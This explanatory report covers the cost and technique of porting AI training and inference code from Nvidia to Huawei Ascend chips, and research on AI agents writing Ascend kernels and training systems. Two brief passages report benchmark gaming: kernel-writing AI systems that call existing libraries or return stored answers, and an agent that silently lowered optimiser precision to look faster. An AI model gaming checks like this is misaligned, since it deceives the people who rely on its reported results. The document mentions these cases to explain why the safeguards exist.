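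A laboratory can break the "Nvidia first" pattern by working with another chip maker before release. V4 had release-day support on Ascend. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July, with support from both Huawei and Alibaba, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). These cases show that the industry puts Nvidia first out of habit rather than technical necessity. But they concern finished models, and a laboratory that trains on Nvidia chips will still find most of its training problems on those chips.

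Shan and Patel think a Chinese version of the loop has begun. Huawei has chips but no frontier laboratory to test them, beyond its own work on the Pangu models, while DeepSeek has frontier models but can't buy the computing power it needs. They call the Huawei ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI agrees that such a loop could form, partly because Chinese laboratories may share details of their models more freely than closed Western ones, but it calls the loop nascent.

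The two judgements rest partly on different evidence. Shan and Patel examined an Ascend 950PR and the code DeepSeek had tuned for it. Epoch AI's examples include an earlier failure to train a DeepSeek model on Ascend. Ascend could also support a close partner's model well while supporting other developers' models poorly.

### What developers say a move costs

James Wang, who develops AI models at a research institute in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that his team's training process depends on CUDA and needs substantial rewriting for Ascend (*China's top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips*, 10 August 2026). He estimated that switching could add at least 50% to the team's time and costs, according to a Vietnamese report by VTC News (*Chip nội địa phát triển, ngành AI Trung Quốc vẫn khó rời*). Several outlets have repeated that figure.

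This estimate is weak evidence for any general claim because it is one person's forecast for one team, and it has no upper limit. It also doesn't separate the one-time cost of rewriting code from the cost of running more slowly, which recurs with every job. Only the rewriting cost would shrink as a share of spending on a large project. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) cited the estimate while suggesting that software may have replaced chips as the biggest obstacle, which one estimate can't establish.

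An unnamed engineer in Beijing who is moving language-model work to Ascend gave the same newspaper more useful figures, because they distinguish between models. For open models such as DeepSeek's, he said, training on Ascend might take two or three engineers about a month longer than on Nvidia, or two to three engineer-months, since they can use tools that others have already built. Kimi K3 might take about ten engineers more than six extra months, or at least 60 engineer-months, because Moonshot had published the model's weights but not its code. Jiang reports in *Tech war*, a separate South China Morning Post article, that the chairman of the voice-recognition company iFlytek said domestic chips could delay model development by three months. All of these figures are recollections or guesses by people doing the work, and nobody has published a controlled comparison. But they suggest that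 the amount of extra work depends heavily on how much someone else has already ported.

### When a move pays for itself

A developer who can choose between Nvidia and Ascend has to weigh the one-off cost of porting each model or code base against the running cost on Ascend, where each useful operation may cost more or less than on Nvidia.

Break-even volume = one-off porting cost ÷ (cost per useful operation on Nvidia − cost per useful operation on Ascend)

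If Ascend costs as much as Nvidia per useful operation, or more, a developer will never recover the cost of porting its software to Ascend, however much work it runs on the chips. The cost per useful operation is roughly the chip's price divided by the useful work it does over its life. That work depends on the chip's rated speed and how much of that speed the software achieves.

Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. It found no authoritative figure for the 950DT. The table shows each chip's rated performance divided by its assumed price, using the top version of the 950DT.

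| Per $1,000 of chip | B300 | 950DT | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic | 338 TFLOPS | 100 TFLOPS | 3.4× |
| FP8 arithmetic | 113 TFLOPS | 52 TFLOPS | 2.2× |
| BF16 arithmetic | 56 TFLOPS | 27 TFLOPS | 2.1× |
| Memory bandwidth | 200 GB/s | 200 GB/s | none |
| Memory capacity | 7.2 GB | 7.2 GB | none |

Epoch AI's headline gap of 3.4 times applies to FP4, Nvidia's strongest format. In FP8 and BF16, which are more common in training, the gap is a little over two times. Even with that smaller gap, a buyer free to choose would pick Nvidia for work limited by arithmetic, which includes most prefill and much of training. This would be true even if CANN were as good as CUDA and porting cost nothing, so software lock-in adds little for this work. If Nvidia's software achieves 40% of the B300's FP8 peak, the 950DT would have to reach 87% of its own peak to match it per dollar,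 and large training runs don't come close to that. In FP4 it would need 135%, which is impossible.

Decode is different because it depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is the same on both chips. If software on each achieves 60% of peak bandwidth, switching saves nothing. A new developer could then reasonably choose either chip, but one with working CUDA code would stay with Nvidia because of lock-in.

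The cost of porting can also outweigh a modest discount. If the 950DT cost $16,000 (an invented price), two of them would match the bandwidth of one B300 for $32,000 instead of $40,000, saving $4,000 per Ascend chip. A hard port might take 60 engineer-months, the Beijing engineer's figure, although he was talking about training. At an assumed $15,000 per engineer-month, the port would cost $900,000 and pay for itself at 225 Ascend chips. A company that needed only 100 would lose money by moving. If code published by others cut the work to three engineer-months, the port would cost $45,000 and pay for itself at 12 chips.

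For the largest operators, the one-off cost of porting hardly matters. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Spread over that fleet, a $900,000 port costs less than $6 per chip, and a hundred such ports would cost about $560 per chip. A lasting shortfall in speed is much more expensive. If Ascend software achieved 48% of peak bandwidth against Nvidia's 60%, the whole saving from the $16,000 price would disappear, however many chips the operator bought. Large developers therefore have more to lose from slow kernels than from porting costs, which mainly deter small developers.

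The tie in memory bandwidth per dollar is fragile because it depends on two round prices. If a 950DT cost $25,000, the B300 would offer 25% more bandwidth per dollar. The example also leaves out electricity, servers and networks, and two chips doing the work of one will usually need more of each. A 950DT with only 96 GB of memory can hold fewer users' KV caches at once. Large batches also change the comparison, because decode becomes limited less by bandwidth and more by arithmetic. SemiAnalysis saw a sign of this when it tested AMD's chips with multi-token prediction, which uses idle arithmetic units to guess several tokens ahead. The technique sped up decode for small batches but tended to make it worse at the highest throughputs, where few units were idle.

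Nvidia's chips haven't always been so clearly the better value. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascend 910B and the H100, both released in 2022 and priced at about $16,000 and $44,000 respectively, offered equal 16-bit arithmetic per dollar, though the 910B's slower memory and links made it less useful for large jobs. Because the two chips were that close in value, software had more influence on which one developers chose.

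All of these comparisons assume that the buyer can get a B300 for $40,000. If the 950DT costs $20,000, the B300 would have to cost about $87,000 for the two chips to provide the same FP8 arithmetic per dollar. A Chinese developer who can't lawfully buy a B300 has to compare the 950DT with the Nvidia computing power still available to rent or buy, at the prices the restrictions have produced.

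## How code is ported to Ascend

Adapting a model's code to Ascend chips requires more work from the programmer than adapting it to Nvidia's. Ready-made operators handle most of this work for developers running common models. Porting becomes harder when an operator is missing or slow, and much of the difficulty comes from how Huawei designs the chip's core.

### The Ascend core

The Cube and Vector units in a recent Ascend AI Core are independent cores, usually one Cube core and two Vector cores. Each core loads its own code and has its own Scalar unit for simple work such as loop counters, according to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, a manual page for the newest core design. In one clock cycle, a Cube core multiplies two 16×16 blocks of 16-bit numbers, and a Vector core processes 256 bytes, or 64 numbers of 32 bits each.

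These cores work on data in small buffers beside them. A tile for the Cube core goes from the chip's main memory into the L1 buffer. Pieces of it then go into L0A, which holds the left-hand matrix, or L0B, which holds the right-hand one. The result builds up in L0C. Each Vector core has a Unified Buffer (UB), which holds 192 KB on Huawei's 910B-based A2 products, according to Triton-Ascend's *Triton Operator Development Guide*.

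The programmer, or a compiler acting for the programmer, decides when each tile moves. The copying engines and arithmetic units run in parallel without automatic synchronization, so a kernel has to set a flag when a tile has arrived and make the arithmetic unit wait for that flag. If the kernel starts the next copy too early, it overwrites numbers still in use. If a flag has no matching wait, the kernel may hang until it times out. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x* describes the same rules for the older core in the A2 and A3 products.

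A CUDA programmer instead writes code for one thread and launches thousands of copies. The chip runs them in groups of 32, called warps, and switches to another warp whenever one is waiting for memory. A simple kernel can therefore run fairly well even if the programmer gave little thought to moving data. On Ascend, the arithmetic units usually sit idle when a tile of data arrives late. The difference is smaller for experts, because the fastest Nvidia kernels also manage buffers and copies by hand.

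The chip has two more parts for work that suits neither kind of core. The AI CPU is a set of small Arm processors for code with many branches. Shan and colleagues describe how Huawei uses it to serve DeepSeek's V4. Once per decoding step, the AI CPU uses the length of each user's text to calculate how to divide the attention work among the cores. The model's layers then reuse that plan, and the chip avoids a slow round trip to the server's main processor. The 950 adds a communication engine, the CCU, which moves data between chips and sums it without occupying the AI Cores.

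### What the 950 changes

Huawei's page for version 351x doesn't name a chip, but the features it describes match the 950's. Each Vector core gains four warp schedulers and can run up to 2,048 threads in the GPU style (SIMT), so a CUDA kernel that gathers scattered data can keep more of its original structure. The threads share 128 KB of registers, so each gets 16 registers when all 2,048 run and 127 when 256 or fewer do. The cache for these threads takes up to 128 KB of the Unified Buffer, which block-by-block programming also needs.

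Smaller memory reads help the same kind of kernel. If a program needs 64 bytes from a random place, a 512-byte read wastes seven-eighths of the data it brings in, and a 128-byte read wastes half.

The new core can also send results straight from L0C to the Unified Buffer, and from there back to L1. On the older design, the Cube and Vector cores could exchange data only through main memory. But Huawei removed some old routes, including the direct one from main memory to L0A and L0B, and changed the recommended arrangement of numbers in L0A. Low-level code written for the 910C may therefore need changes before it runs well, or at all, on the 950.

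### An attention kernel, step by step

Attention shows why these details matter, because it keeps switching between Cube and Vector work. For each token the model has a query, a key and a value, each a row of numbers. It multiplies the queries Q by the keys K to get a table of scores S, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values V. For 32,768 tokens, the score table of a single attention head would take up 4 GB in 32-bit numbers. FlashAttention, the standard method, never stores the whole table. It works through the keys and values one tile at a time and keeps three things for each query: the largest score so far (m), a running sum (l) and a running output (O). For each new tile it calculates:

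new m = the larger of m and the biggest score in the row

P = exp(S − new m)

new l = exp(m − new m) × l + the sum of the row of P

new O = exp(m − new m) × O + P × V

After the last tile, it divides O by l. The factor exp(m − new m) corrects the earlier results whenever a later tile contains a larger score.

*Flash Attention Kernel*, PTO ISA's documentation of an open-source kernel for Ascend, splits this into four stages. Suppose a tile covers 128 queries and 128 keys, and each query, key and value consists of 128 numbers of 16 bits each.

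1. The Cube core multiplies the query tile by the key tile, which take up 32 KB each. The result is 128 × 128 scores in 32-bit numbers, or 64 KB.
2. The two Vector cores take 64 rows each. They find the largest scores, calculate the exponentials and store P in 16 bits, which takes 32 KB in all.
3. The Cube core multiplies P by the 32 KB value tile and produces a partial output of 64 KB.
4. The Vector cores correct the running output and add the partial output to it.

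The Vector cores' buffers limit the tile size. In the table, scores and weights each have two copies so that a Vector core can work on one tile while the next arrives.

| Space needed in one Vector core's buffer | 128 keys per tile | 256 keys per tile |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, two copies | 64 KB | 128 KB |
| Weights P, two copies | 32 KB | 64 KB |
| Partial output | 32 KB | 32 KB |
| Running output | 32 KB | 32 KB |
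| Total | 160 KB | 256 KB |
| Available on A2 products | 192 KB | 192 KB |

The values of m and l add only half a kilobyte. A tile of 128 keys fits, but a tile of 256 fits only if the Vector cores process it in slices. The PTO ISA kernel accepts tiles of 128, 256 or 512 keys on the 910B. Larger tiles require fewer hand-overs between cores, so Triton-Ascend's guide recommends the largest block that fits. That advice doesn't apply to Nvidia chips, where Nvidia warns that enlarging an attention kernel's tiles alone can reduce performance.

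The kernel also has to keep both kinds of core busy. At the newer core's rated speed, the two matrix multiplications take 512 cycles each, or 1,024 in total. A Vector core needs 128 cycles to go once through its half of the scores, so about eight passes (scaling, finding the maximum, subtracting, exponentiating, summing, converting, correcting and adding) also take 1,024 cycles. This is a rough count, since exponentials can take longer and a good kernel merges some passes. Each tile would take about 2,048 cycles if the cores took turns, and half that if their work overlapped perfectly.

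To get the overlap, the Cube core must calculate the scores for tile 2 while the Vector cores work on tile 1, then multiply tile 1's weights by the values while the Vector cores work on tile 2. Huawei's *FlashAttention Operator Performance Optimization*, a tuning case study, starts from a kernel that overlaps the work poorly. A chart of the kernel's activity shows large gaps on both the Cube and Vector sides. The kernel also uses only 158 KB of the Unified Buffer, which leaves room for larger blocks.

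In the same case study, cores can get unequal shares of the work. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the early rows of the score table need less work than the later ones. Huawei's example has eight rows of blocks and nine cores. If each core takes one row, the first core has one block to calculate, the eighth has eight and the ninth has none. Splitting the 36 blocks evenly would give each core four and halve the time.

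On the older core, the Cube and Vector units have to exchange data through main memory. For each tile, sending the scores, weights and partial output out and back creates 320 KB of traffic, compared with 64 KB for reading the keys and values. The chip's shared cache can absorb much of the exchange traffic, but the 950's direct routes can remove it altogether if someone rewrites the kernel to use them.

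### What goes wrong with a copied CUDA tiling

A GPU programmer would probably treat the same 128×128 tile as one block and keep the scores in the registers of a few hundred threads. A direct port to Ascend gives all 128 rows to one Vector core, which then needs 64 KB for scores, 32 KB for weights and 64 KB for each of the two outputs. The total, 224 KB, exceeds the 192 KB buffer even without second copies. Triton-Ascend's *CV Fusion Operator Development* shows the usual remedy, which is to split the Cube core's result evenly between two Vector cores.

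A kernel that overflows the buffer won't compile, so this mistake is easy to notice. Triton-Ascend's *UB Overflow Troubleshooting Guide* shows an error message for a kernel that needs 3,072,256 bits (375 KB) when the buffer holds 1,572,864 (192 KB). But the cause can be obscure. According to the guide, one setting for how maximum and minimum operations treat invalid numbers makes the compiler add extra checks, which take up much more of the buffer.

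Other mistakes make a kernel run slowly. GPU code often starts one task per tile and lets the hardware distribute the tasks among its cores. For eight prompts of 4,096 tokens and 32 attention heads, tiles of 128 queries make 8,192 tasks. One die of a 910C has 24 AI Cores, so it would need 342 rounds, with startup overhead in each. Triton-Ascend recommends starting one task per core and having each task loop over its share of the tiles, about 341 in this example. With 64 prompts, the original code wouldn't run because it would start 65,536 tasks, one more than the interface allows.

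Narrow tables cause another slowdown. Each row of a table in the Unified Buffer has to fill a multiple of 32 bytes, and the software pads rows that don't. A table of 2,048 rows with three 16-bit numbers each holds 12 KB of data but takes up 64 KB after padding. If the kernel uses both Cube and Vector cores, the multiple is 512 bytes and the same table takes up 1 MB. The guide's workaround is to load the table as one long row and rearrange it on the chip.

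Scattered reads need similar care. One Triton-Ascend example is a kernel that picks individual values out of a list in main memory. The faster version first copies the whole list into the Unified Buffer and picks the values there. This raised the copying engine's time from 0.7 to 1.0 microseconds, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have rejected the change. But the engine's share of the total time rose from 0.8% to 6.6%, which implies that the whole kernel's time fell from about 86 to 16 microseconds.

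### From the PyTorch adapter to Ascend C

The easiest way to port code to Ascend is through the PyTorch adapter, torch_npu. *GPU Triton算子迁移*, Triton-Ascend's guide to moving GPU code, starts with a search through the Python files. The developer replaces "cuda" with "npu" wherever the code chooses a device, swaps calls to Nvidia-only functions for their Ascend counterparts, and deletes code that only checks for GPUs. If every operation already has an Ascend kernel, the developer then only has to test the code.

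A team that only wants to serve a well-known model can use vLLM-Ascend, a plug-in that lets users keep the vLLM engine's usual commands. Its maintainers have to keep up with both vLLM's releases and its development code. A change logged in vLLM Ascend's *vllm_ascend* names the release and the exact version of the development code that it matches. vLLM Ascend's *Release note* includes fixes for a fault in detecting Ascend devices and for DeepSeek models, which hadn't worked properly with an operator that combines calculation and communication.

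Triton-Ascend is for developers who have written their own kernels in Triton. The guide advises them to first get the kernel to compile and give correct results without changing its body, and only then change how it divides the work. An automatic tuner can try different block sizes and compiler settings and keep the fastest combination. It only chooses among variants of the developer's kernel, so it can't add a loop over tiles or make the kernel load a list in one piece.

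TileLang gives the programmer more control over the tiles, but on the 950 its compiler still schedules the code and inserts synchronisation, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. TileLang predates DeepSeek's September 2026 release. Its developers published it in January 2025, and a separate Ascend version followed in September 2025, as TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* reports.

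Ascend C takes the most work, because the programmer manages buffers, copies and flags directly. But developers can start from templates in Huawei's CATLASS library, which added 950 examples for matrix multiplication and attention in April 2026. Teams usually write Ascend C for an operator that nobody has written yet, or for one that takes up so much of the running time that a small speedup justifies weeks of work.

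### Porting a whole model

A model uses dozens of kinds of operation, and porting starts with finding those that have no Ascend kernel. They are easy to miss because software often runs them on the server's main processor, which gives correct answers but very slowly. *ds4 ascend*, a public port of DeepSeek's V4 Flash to two Ascend devices, has a switch that stops the program instead of letting it use the main processor this way. Its developer then wrote the missing kernels in Ascend C, including parts of attention and of the expert layers, and aimed for correct results before speed.

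The 910C can't calculate in FP8 or FP4, so a model published in those formats must be converted to BF16, which takes more memory, or to 8-bit integers, which can reduce accuracy. The 950 supports both FP8 and MXFP4, a shared industry format for 4-bit numbers. Lockwood's list of the 950's formats doesn't include NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format, so a model released in NVFP4 would still need conversion. Each conversion can also make the ported model answer differently from the original.

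Communication code has to suit Huawei's network. HCCL, Huawei's library for moving data between chips, offers standard operations such as all-reduce. According to Huawei's *HCCL* page, individual operations worked on the 950 in March 2026, and in April developers could include them in a precompiled sequence. Expert parallelism is harder because each token goes to different chips. SGLang's *sgl kernel npu* describes a test on a 384-chip system in which each batch has 4,096 tokens, each token consists of 7,168 numbers, and each goes to eight experts. In every expert layer, each batch sends out up to 235 MB as 8-bit integers and gets back up to 470 MB in BF16. Even at the 910C's full rated link speed, the two transfers would take about 0.6 and 1.2 milliseconds, so the software has to do other work during them. Fused operators can do this by calculating and communicating in the same kernel, and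 Huawei uses them to serve V4.

Then the team has to check the results. It can save the output of each stage on Nvidia chips, give the Ascend version the same inputs, and look for the first stage where the outputs differ by more than rounding would explain. *ds4 ascend* did this with an ordinary processor as the reference. The port had two bugs unrelated to the mathematics. Faulty bookkeeping threw small weights out of memory, and the program freed a table of position data while a kernel was still reading it. Bugs of the second kind can come and go with timing, so one correct run doesn't rule them out.

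The choice of reference also affects which errors a test can catch. Triton-Ascend's *融合注意力(Fused Attention)* checks its example attention kernel against the one in torch_npu. That will catch most mistakes in the new kernel, but not an error the two share. Results are also easier to compare if a kernel always adds numbers in the same order. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek wrote V4's kernels so that a result doesn't depend on how many requests share the batch. This makes the kernels somewhat slower, but it rules out one harmless cause of a discrepancy.

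Whole-model tests are less sensitive. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1's Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2* reports that DeepSeek's R1 model reproduced its published mathematics scores on Ascend. One of the two tests has 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. A matching score shows that the port has no serious fault, but it can miss the small errors that can build up in training.

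The last step is profiling with Huawei's msProf tool, which records how long each kernel runs and how much of that time goes to each part of the core. If copying takes up most of the time, the developer can change the tile size or the arrangement of the data. If the Cube and Vector cores take turns, the developer can overlap their work. Two operations also have to queue if they need the same section of the Unified Buffer at the same time. The older core allows one read or one write per cycle in each group of sections, while the newer one allows either two reads or one read and one write. Code written to avoid these queues on the older core may therefore include precautions that the newer one doesn't need.

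### CANN's source code and DeepSeek's libraries

Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025, and HCCL followed on 30 November. Developers who suspect a fault in a Huawei operator can now read the code and repair it, whereas before they could do little except report the problem. They can also adapt the operator for a new model. The community is still small for a platform meant to replace CUDA. Huawei counts just over 5,200 active CANN developers a month, according to Dünya's *DeepSeek ve Huawei Nvidia'ya karşı birleşti*. Huawei can also still change things that others depend on. In July 2026, it warned users of *SHMEM*, another of its communication libraries, to read before upgrading about changes in how the library signals that a transfer has finished.

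On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend kernels that it had tuned for its own models. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices in BF16, FP8 and FP4. DeepEP-Ascend sends tokens to their experts and combines the results, for both training and serving. TileLang gained native support for the Ascend 950, and DeepSeek updated three existing libraries: FlashMLA for attention, TileKernels for general vector and memory operations, and DeepSelect for selecting items from data. *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that TileLang handles most of the operators used to train the V4 models, and that each of these now has a fast Ascend version. If so, DeepSeek has the TileLang kernels it would need to train such a model on Ascend, although a large training run needs much more than kernels.

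The new libraries use the same interfaces as the Nvidia versions. DeepGEMM-Ascend keeps the same Python package name and form of function calls, so a program that calls DeepGEMM in 200 places can keep nearly all those lines. The library handles Ascend's instructions and data layouts internally. This saves the most work for teams that already build on DeepSeek's libraries. Someone still has to port any kernels a team wrote itself, and check and tune the whole model.

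DeepSeek also reported that some BF16 matrix multiplications on the 950DT reached 99.8% of the chip's theoretical peak, according to Mynavi News. DeepSeek measured this itself, and the figure applies only under certain conditions. It is also unclear whether the peak covers the whole chip or only its Cube cores. Lockwood notes that Huawei's ratings for the 950PR add the Cube and Vector cores together, and a matrix multiplication that runs on the Cube cores alone can't get that close to the combined figure. If the 950DT is rated the same way and its Vector cores are twice as fast in 16-bit as in 32-bit, the Cube cores account for about 89% of the total, or roughly 486 of the top 950DT's 547 TFLOPS. The result would still show that software needn't limit large matrix multiplications on this chip. But 486 TFLOPS is only about 22% of the B300's rated BF16 speed, and better kernels can't close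 that gap because it comes from the hardware.

A fast matrix kernel also speeds up only part of a model. If matrix multiplication took half of the running time and went from 80% to 99.8% of peak speed, the whole job would take about 10% less time. Attention, communication and waiting would make up most of the remaining running time.

Ordinary customers can't yet expect the published communication speeds, because the benchmarks ran on a proof-of-concept kit that DeepSeek says it hasn't distributed publicly, according to TechRadar. DeepEP-Ascend also needs Ascend 950-series chips joined by Huawei's UBMEM links, while DeepGEMM-Ascend needs 950-series chips and version 9.20 of CANN. Early interest was modest. When TechRadar looked, DeepGEMM-Ascend had 515 GitHub stars, against 8,522 for the original, though the original had been public for much longer.

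The hardware requirement leaves out many existing Ascend users. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from the older 910C, according to Lockwood, and neither of the two new libraries runs on them. Their operators can use the earlier Ascend version of TileLang or SGLang's separate communication library, which is also called DeepEP-Ascend. If they need a kernel that neither provides, they have to write it themselves or wait for Huawei to do so.

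## Whether AI systems can write the missing Ascend code

In research published in 2026, AI systems wrote many simple Ascend kernels and sped up the training of small models. But they relied on expert notes or on working Ascend code to copy, and they failed at attention, which every large language model needs. So far, this falls short of a possibility McMahon raised in 2025, that AI systems could write the code needed to move to Ascend. That would make switching much cheaper, because most of the cost is engineers' time. On this argument, a developer would ask a language model for each missing kernel, test the results and have a working port in days. CUDA's large stock of existing code would then be less of an advantage, because new code would cost almost nothing.

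### Why Ascend C is harder for language models than CUDA

Language models learn to program largely from public code, which contains a lot of CUDA and very little Ascend C. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds that the documentation is sparse. It cites an earlier benchmark in which leading models got fewer than 5% of kernels right when they wrote Ascend C directly, though it also gives a figure of 13% for Claude Sonnet 4. In *AgenticCANN*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a newer model, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, for kernels without telling it anything about the chip. It produced no valid kernels for operations more complex than those that treat each number separately.

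Ascend C also leaves more room for mistakes, because the programmer manages the on-chip buffers. For example, every copy into a buffer has to be a multiple of 32 bytes, and Qiu and colleagues found that breaking this rule caused about 40% of initial failures. In one case the model wrote a kernel that copied 50 two-byte numbers, or 100 bytes. The kernel compiled and then crashed, and the error message didn't point to the faulty line. Copying 64 numbers (128 bytes) fixed it. Other mistakes don't cause a crash. A kernel that ignores the few numbers left over after the last full tile still compiles and runs, but it gets the end of the table wrong.

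### Kernels written with expert help

Wen and colleagues at Nanjing University and Huawei worked around the shortage of examples by designing an intermediate language. It resembles Triton and hides details such as the 32-byte rule, but the program must still specify how it divides the data and what it keeps in each buffer. Human experts wrote sample programs for each category of operation. A language model writes the kernel in this language, then translates it into Ascend C in up to four passes. The system compiles the code after each pass and returns any errors to the model to correct.

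They tried this on 52 single operations on an Ascend 910B2. The baseline was PyTorch's standard "eager" mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. (Their description of the set-up doesn't name the language model.) All but one of the kernels compiled, 90.4% gave correct results, and 46.2% ran at least as fast as PyTorch. Converting their percentages into numbers of kernels shows how much the results varied:

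| Type of operation | Kernels tested | Correct | At least as fast as PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Normalisation | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Loss (measuring prediction error) | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Mathematical | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Pooling | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Optimiser (updating weights) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reduction (such as sums and maximums) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 47 | 24 |

The test left out matrix multiplication and convolution because Ascend C's interfaces for the Cube core didn't suit the method. That is a large omission for anyone porting a language model.

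Qiu and colleagues kept Ascend C and instead gave the model short notes on the chip's programming model, hardware limits and available functions, with a formula for tile sizes and a working example. In the main test, V4-Flash wrote kernels for six operations on an Ascend 910B1. A trial succeeded if the kernel compiled and its output matched PyTorch's. Success rates were 90 to 100% for an activation function, two kinds of normalisation and softmax, which turns scores into weights. The rate was 56% for a kernel that fuses an addition with a normalisation, and zero for one that adds a small table to a larger one by repeating the small one.

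Most of the improvement came from the notes. For LayerNorm, one of the normalisations, the success rate was zero without them. It rose to 40% when the prompt described the programming model, 60% with the hardware's limits added, 80% with a worked example and 90% with the full set. Much of the obstacle was therefore missing information, which takes little work to supply. Qiu and colleagues estimate that an expert needs five to eight hours to write notes for each new type of operation, and many of the notes can be reused.

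Qiu and colleagues' speed measurements are less convincing. For the activation function, one table lists a 2.71-fold speedup for a simple repair loop and 1.63-fold for a more autonomous agent, but another table lists the agent's kernel as faster. Their larger benchmark covers 54 operations, but they report detailed results for only 14 simple ones, where the notes raised the number of valid kernels from 8 to 12. For the roughly 40 others, the system used up its budget for model calls, and they give no results. Attention failed in all eight configurations they tried. The models couldn't divide the table of attention scores to fit the on-chip buffer, or make the tile sizes set on the host processor match those the kernel expected.

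### Why beating PyTorch is a low bar

Eager mode is easy to beat when an operation has several small steps, because one custom kernel can do them all while the data stays on the chip. Wen and colleagues attribute much of their speedup on activation, loss and optimiser kernels to this fusion. Where PyTorch already calls one well-tuned kernel, there is less to gain. That probably helps explain why none of the reduction kernels matched eager mode's speed, and why Qiu and colleagues' softmax ran at 0.98 times the baseline speed.

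Small inputs can exaggerate a speedup too. Qiu and colleagues' most impressive result is a normalisation kernel for a Pangu model with one billion parameters, which ran 6.65 times as fast as PyTorch's version. It processes a row of 1,536 numbers, or about 3 KB in 16 bits. PyTorch took 118 microseconds, and nearly all of that must have been overhead, since the calculation itself is tiny. They put normalisation at about 11% of the model's running time and estimate that the new kernel would shorten the whole job by 8 to 10%. (Their raw timings, 1,102 of 5,083 milliseconds, would make the share 22%.)

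A better test is how close a kernel comes to the fastest time the chip allows. Huawei's engineers built a benchmark around that question. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, calculate a limit for the Ascend 910B2 by dividing the work among six units, namely the Cube unit, the Vector unit and four that move data. They assume that every unit runs at its peak rate and that all six overlap perfectly, so the slowest unit sets the time. They then look for the way of dividing the work that makes this time shortest. Each kernel's speed score depends on its own time and two reference times:

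Score = (baseline time − limit) ÷ [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)]

Suppose PyTorch takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 20. A kernel that matches PyTorch scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores a perfect 1. A kernel that takes 50 microseconds is twice as fast as PyTorch but scores only 0.73, because it still takes two and a half times as long as the limit.

The benchmark has 53 operations, from simple activations to sparse attention, and 1,060 public test cases. Data movement is the bottleneck in 63% of those cases, the Vector unit in 26% and the Cube unit in 11%. Most cases therefore test how well a kernel manages memory, which is where language models make many of their mistakes on Ascend. At least half of the cases for each operation have awkward sizes, many of them prime numbers. Gao and colleagues also set aside 80 hidden cases per operation and try to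 block cheating, since some AI systems that write kernels have raised their scores by calling an existing library or returning stored answers. But the researchers publish no scores for any AI system. A later benchmark, *AscendGYM* (2026) from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, tests whether agents can speed up 48 existing kernels on inputs taken from real training and serving, and weighs each speedup against the tokens used to find it.

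Gao and colleagues' survey of earlier work suggests that the gains are much smaller when the starting code is better. A system called AscendOptimizer made 127 operators from Huawei's own code collection 1.19 times as fast on average.

### From kernels to a training system

A kernel is fairly easy to check because a test can compare its output with the right answer in seconds, but a whole training system is harder because some of its faults show up only in long runs.

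*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write whole training systems from an empty folder. For reference, each agent had a trusted system that already trained the same model on the same chip. The agent's first version had to match that system's results bit for bit at hundreds of points in the calculation. The agent could then change the order of operations and fuse kernels, as long as the model learned equally well in real training runs. It couldn't edit the tests, and another agent looked for cheating.

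The tests involved training two small language models on Ascend 910 chips, MiniCPM5 with 1 billion parameters and a version with 130 million. On two chips, the agents raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for the larger model from 40.2% with Huawei's MindSpeed framework to 46.4%, and for the smaller model from 23.0% with PyTorch to 30.6%. An appendix leaves open whether MindSpeed counts operations in the same way, so the size of the larger model's gain is somewhat uncertain.

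Longer runs tested whether the new systems trained properly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the system for the larger model, which was used to run the last 48,000 steps of pre-training on 32 chips. The final loss was 1.3227, almost identical to MindSpeed's 1.3226. On eight benchmarks, the resulting model averaged 0.7 points lower than the one trained with MindSpeed. Individual scores differed more, from 4.7 points lower on a reasoning test to 3.5 points higher on a coding test. With only one run of each system, it is unclear whether those differences are noise. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, wrote the system for the smaller model, which completed pre-training and fine-tuning on two chips and averaged 0.9 points higher than its PyTorch counterpart.

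These results are impressive, but they're a long way from frontier training. Every Ascend chip worked with the whole model, so the agents never had to split a model between chips or send tokens to experts on other chips. A run on tens of thousands of chips would also have to survive frequent hardware failures. He and colleagues say that larger models and long-term maintenance remain untested. Their experiments also show why the checks matter. When they removed the checks and guidance from a test on Nvidia chips, the agent gained speed by reducing the precision of the optimiser's numbers from 32 to 16 bits, which a benchmark that measured only speed would have counted as an improvement.

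The method also depends on having a working system on the target chip, and Huawei had already supplied one. The agents wrote faster replacements for existing software, which is easier than writing the missing software from scratch. A team whose only working version runs on Nvidia chips couldn't require new Ascend code to match its output exactly, because the two kinds of chip round numbers differently.

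### Nvidia's code gets the same help

AI systems can also write CUDA, and they have far more CUDA code than Ascend code to learn from. In all five of He and colleagues' tests on Nvidia's H100, their agents beat the existing training software. In one, the agent wrote a kernel for the backward pass of attention that ran 5.6% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading kernel for Nvidia chips. If AI improved Ascend's and Nvidia's software equally, Ascend would become more usable but no more competitive with Nvidia.

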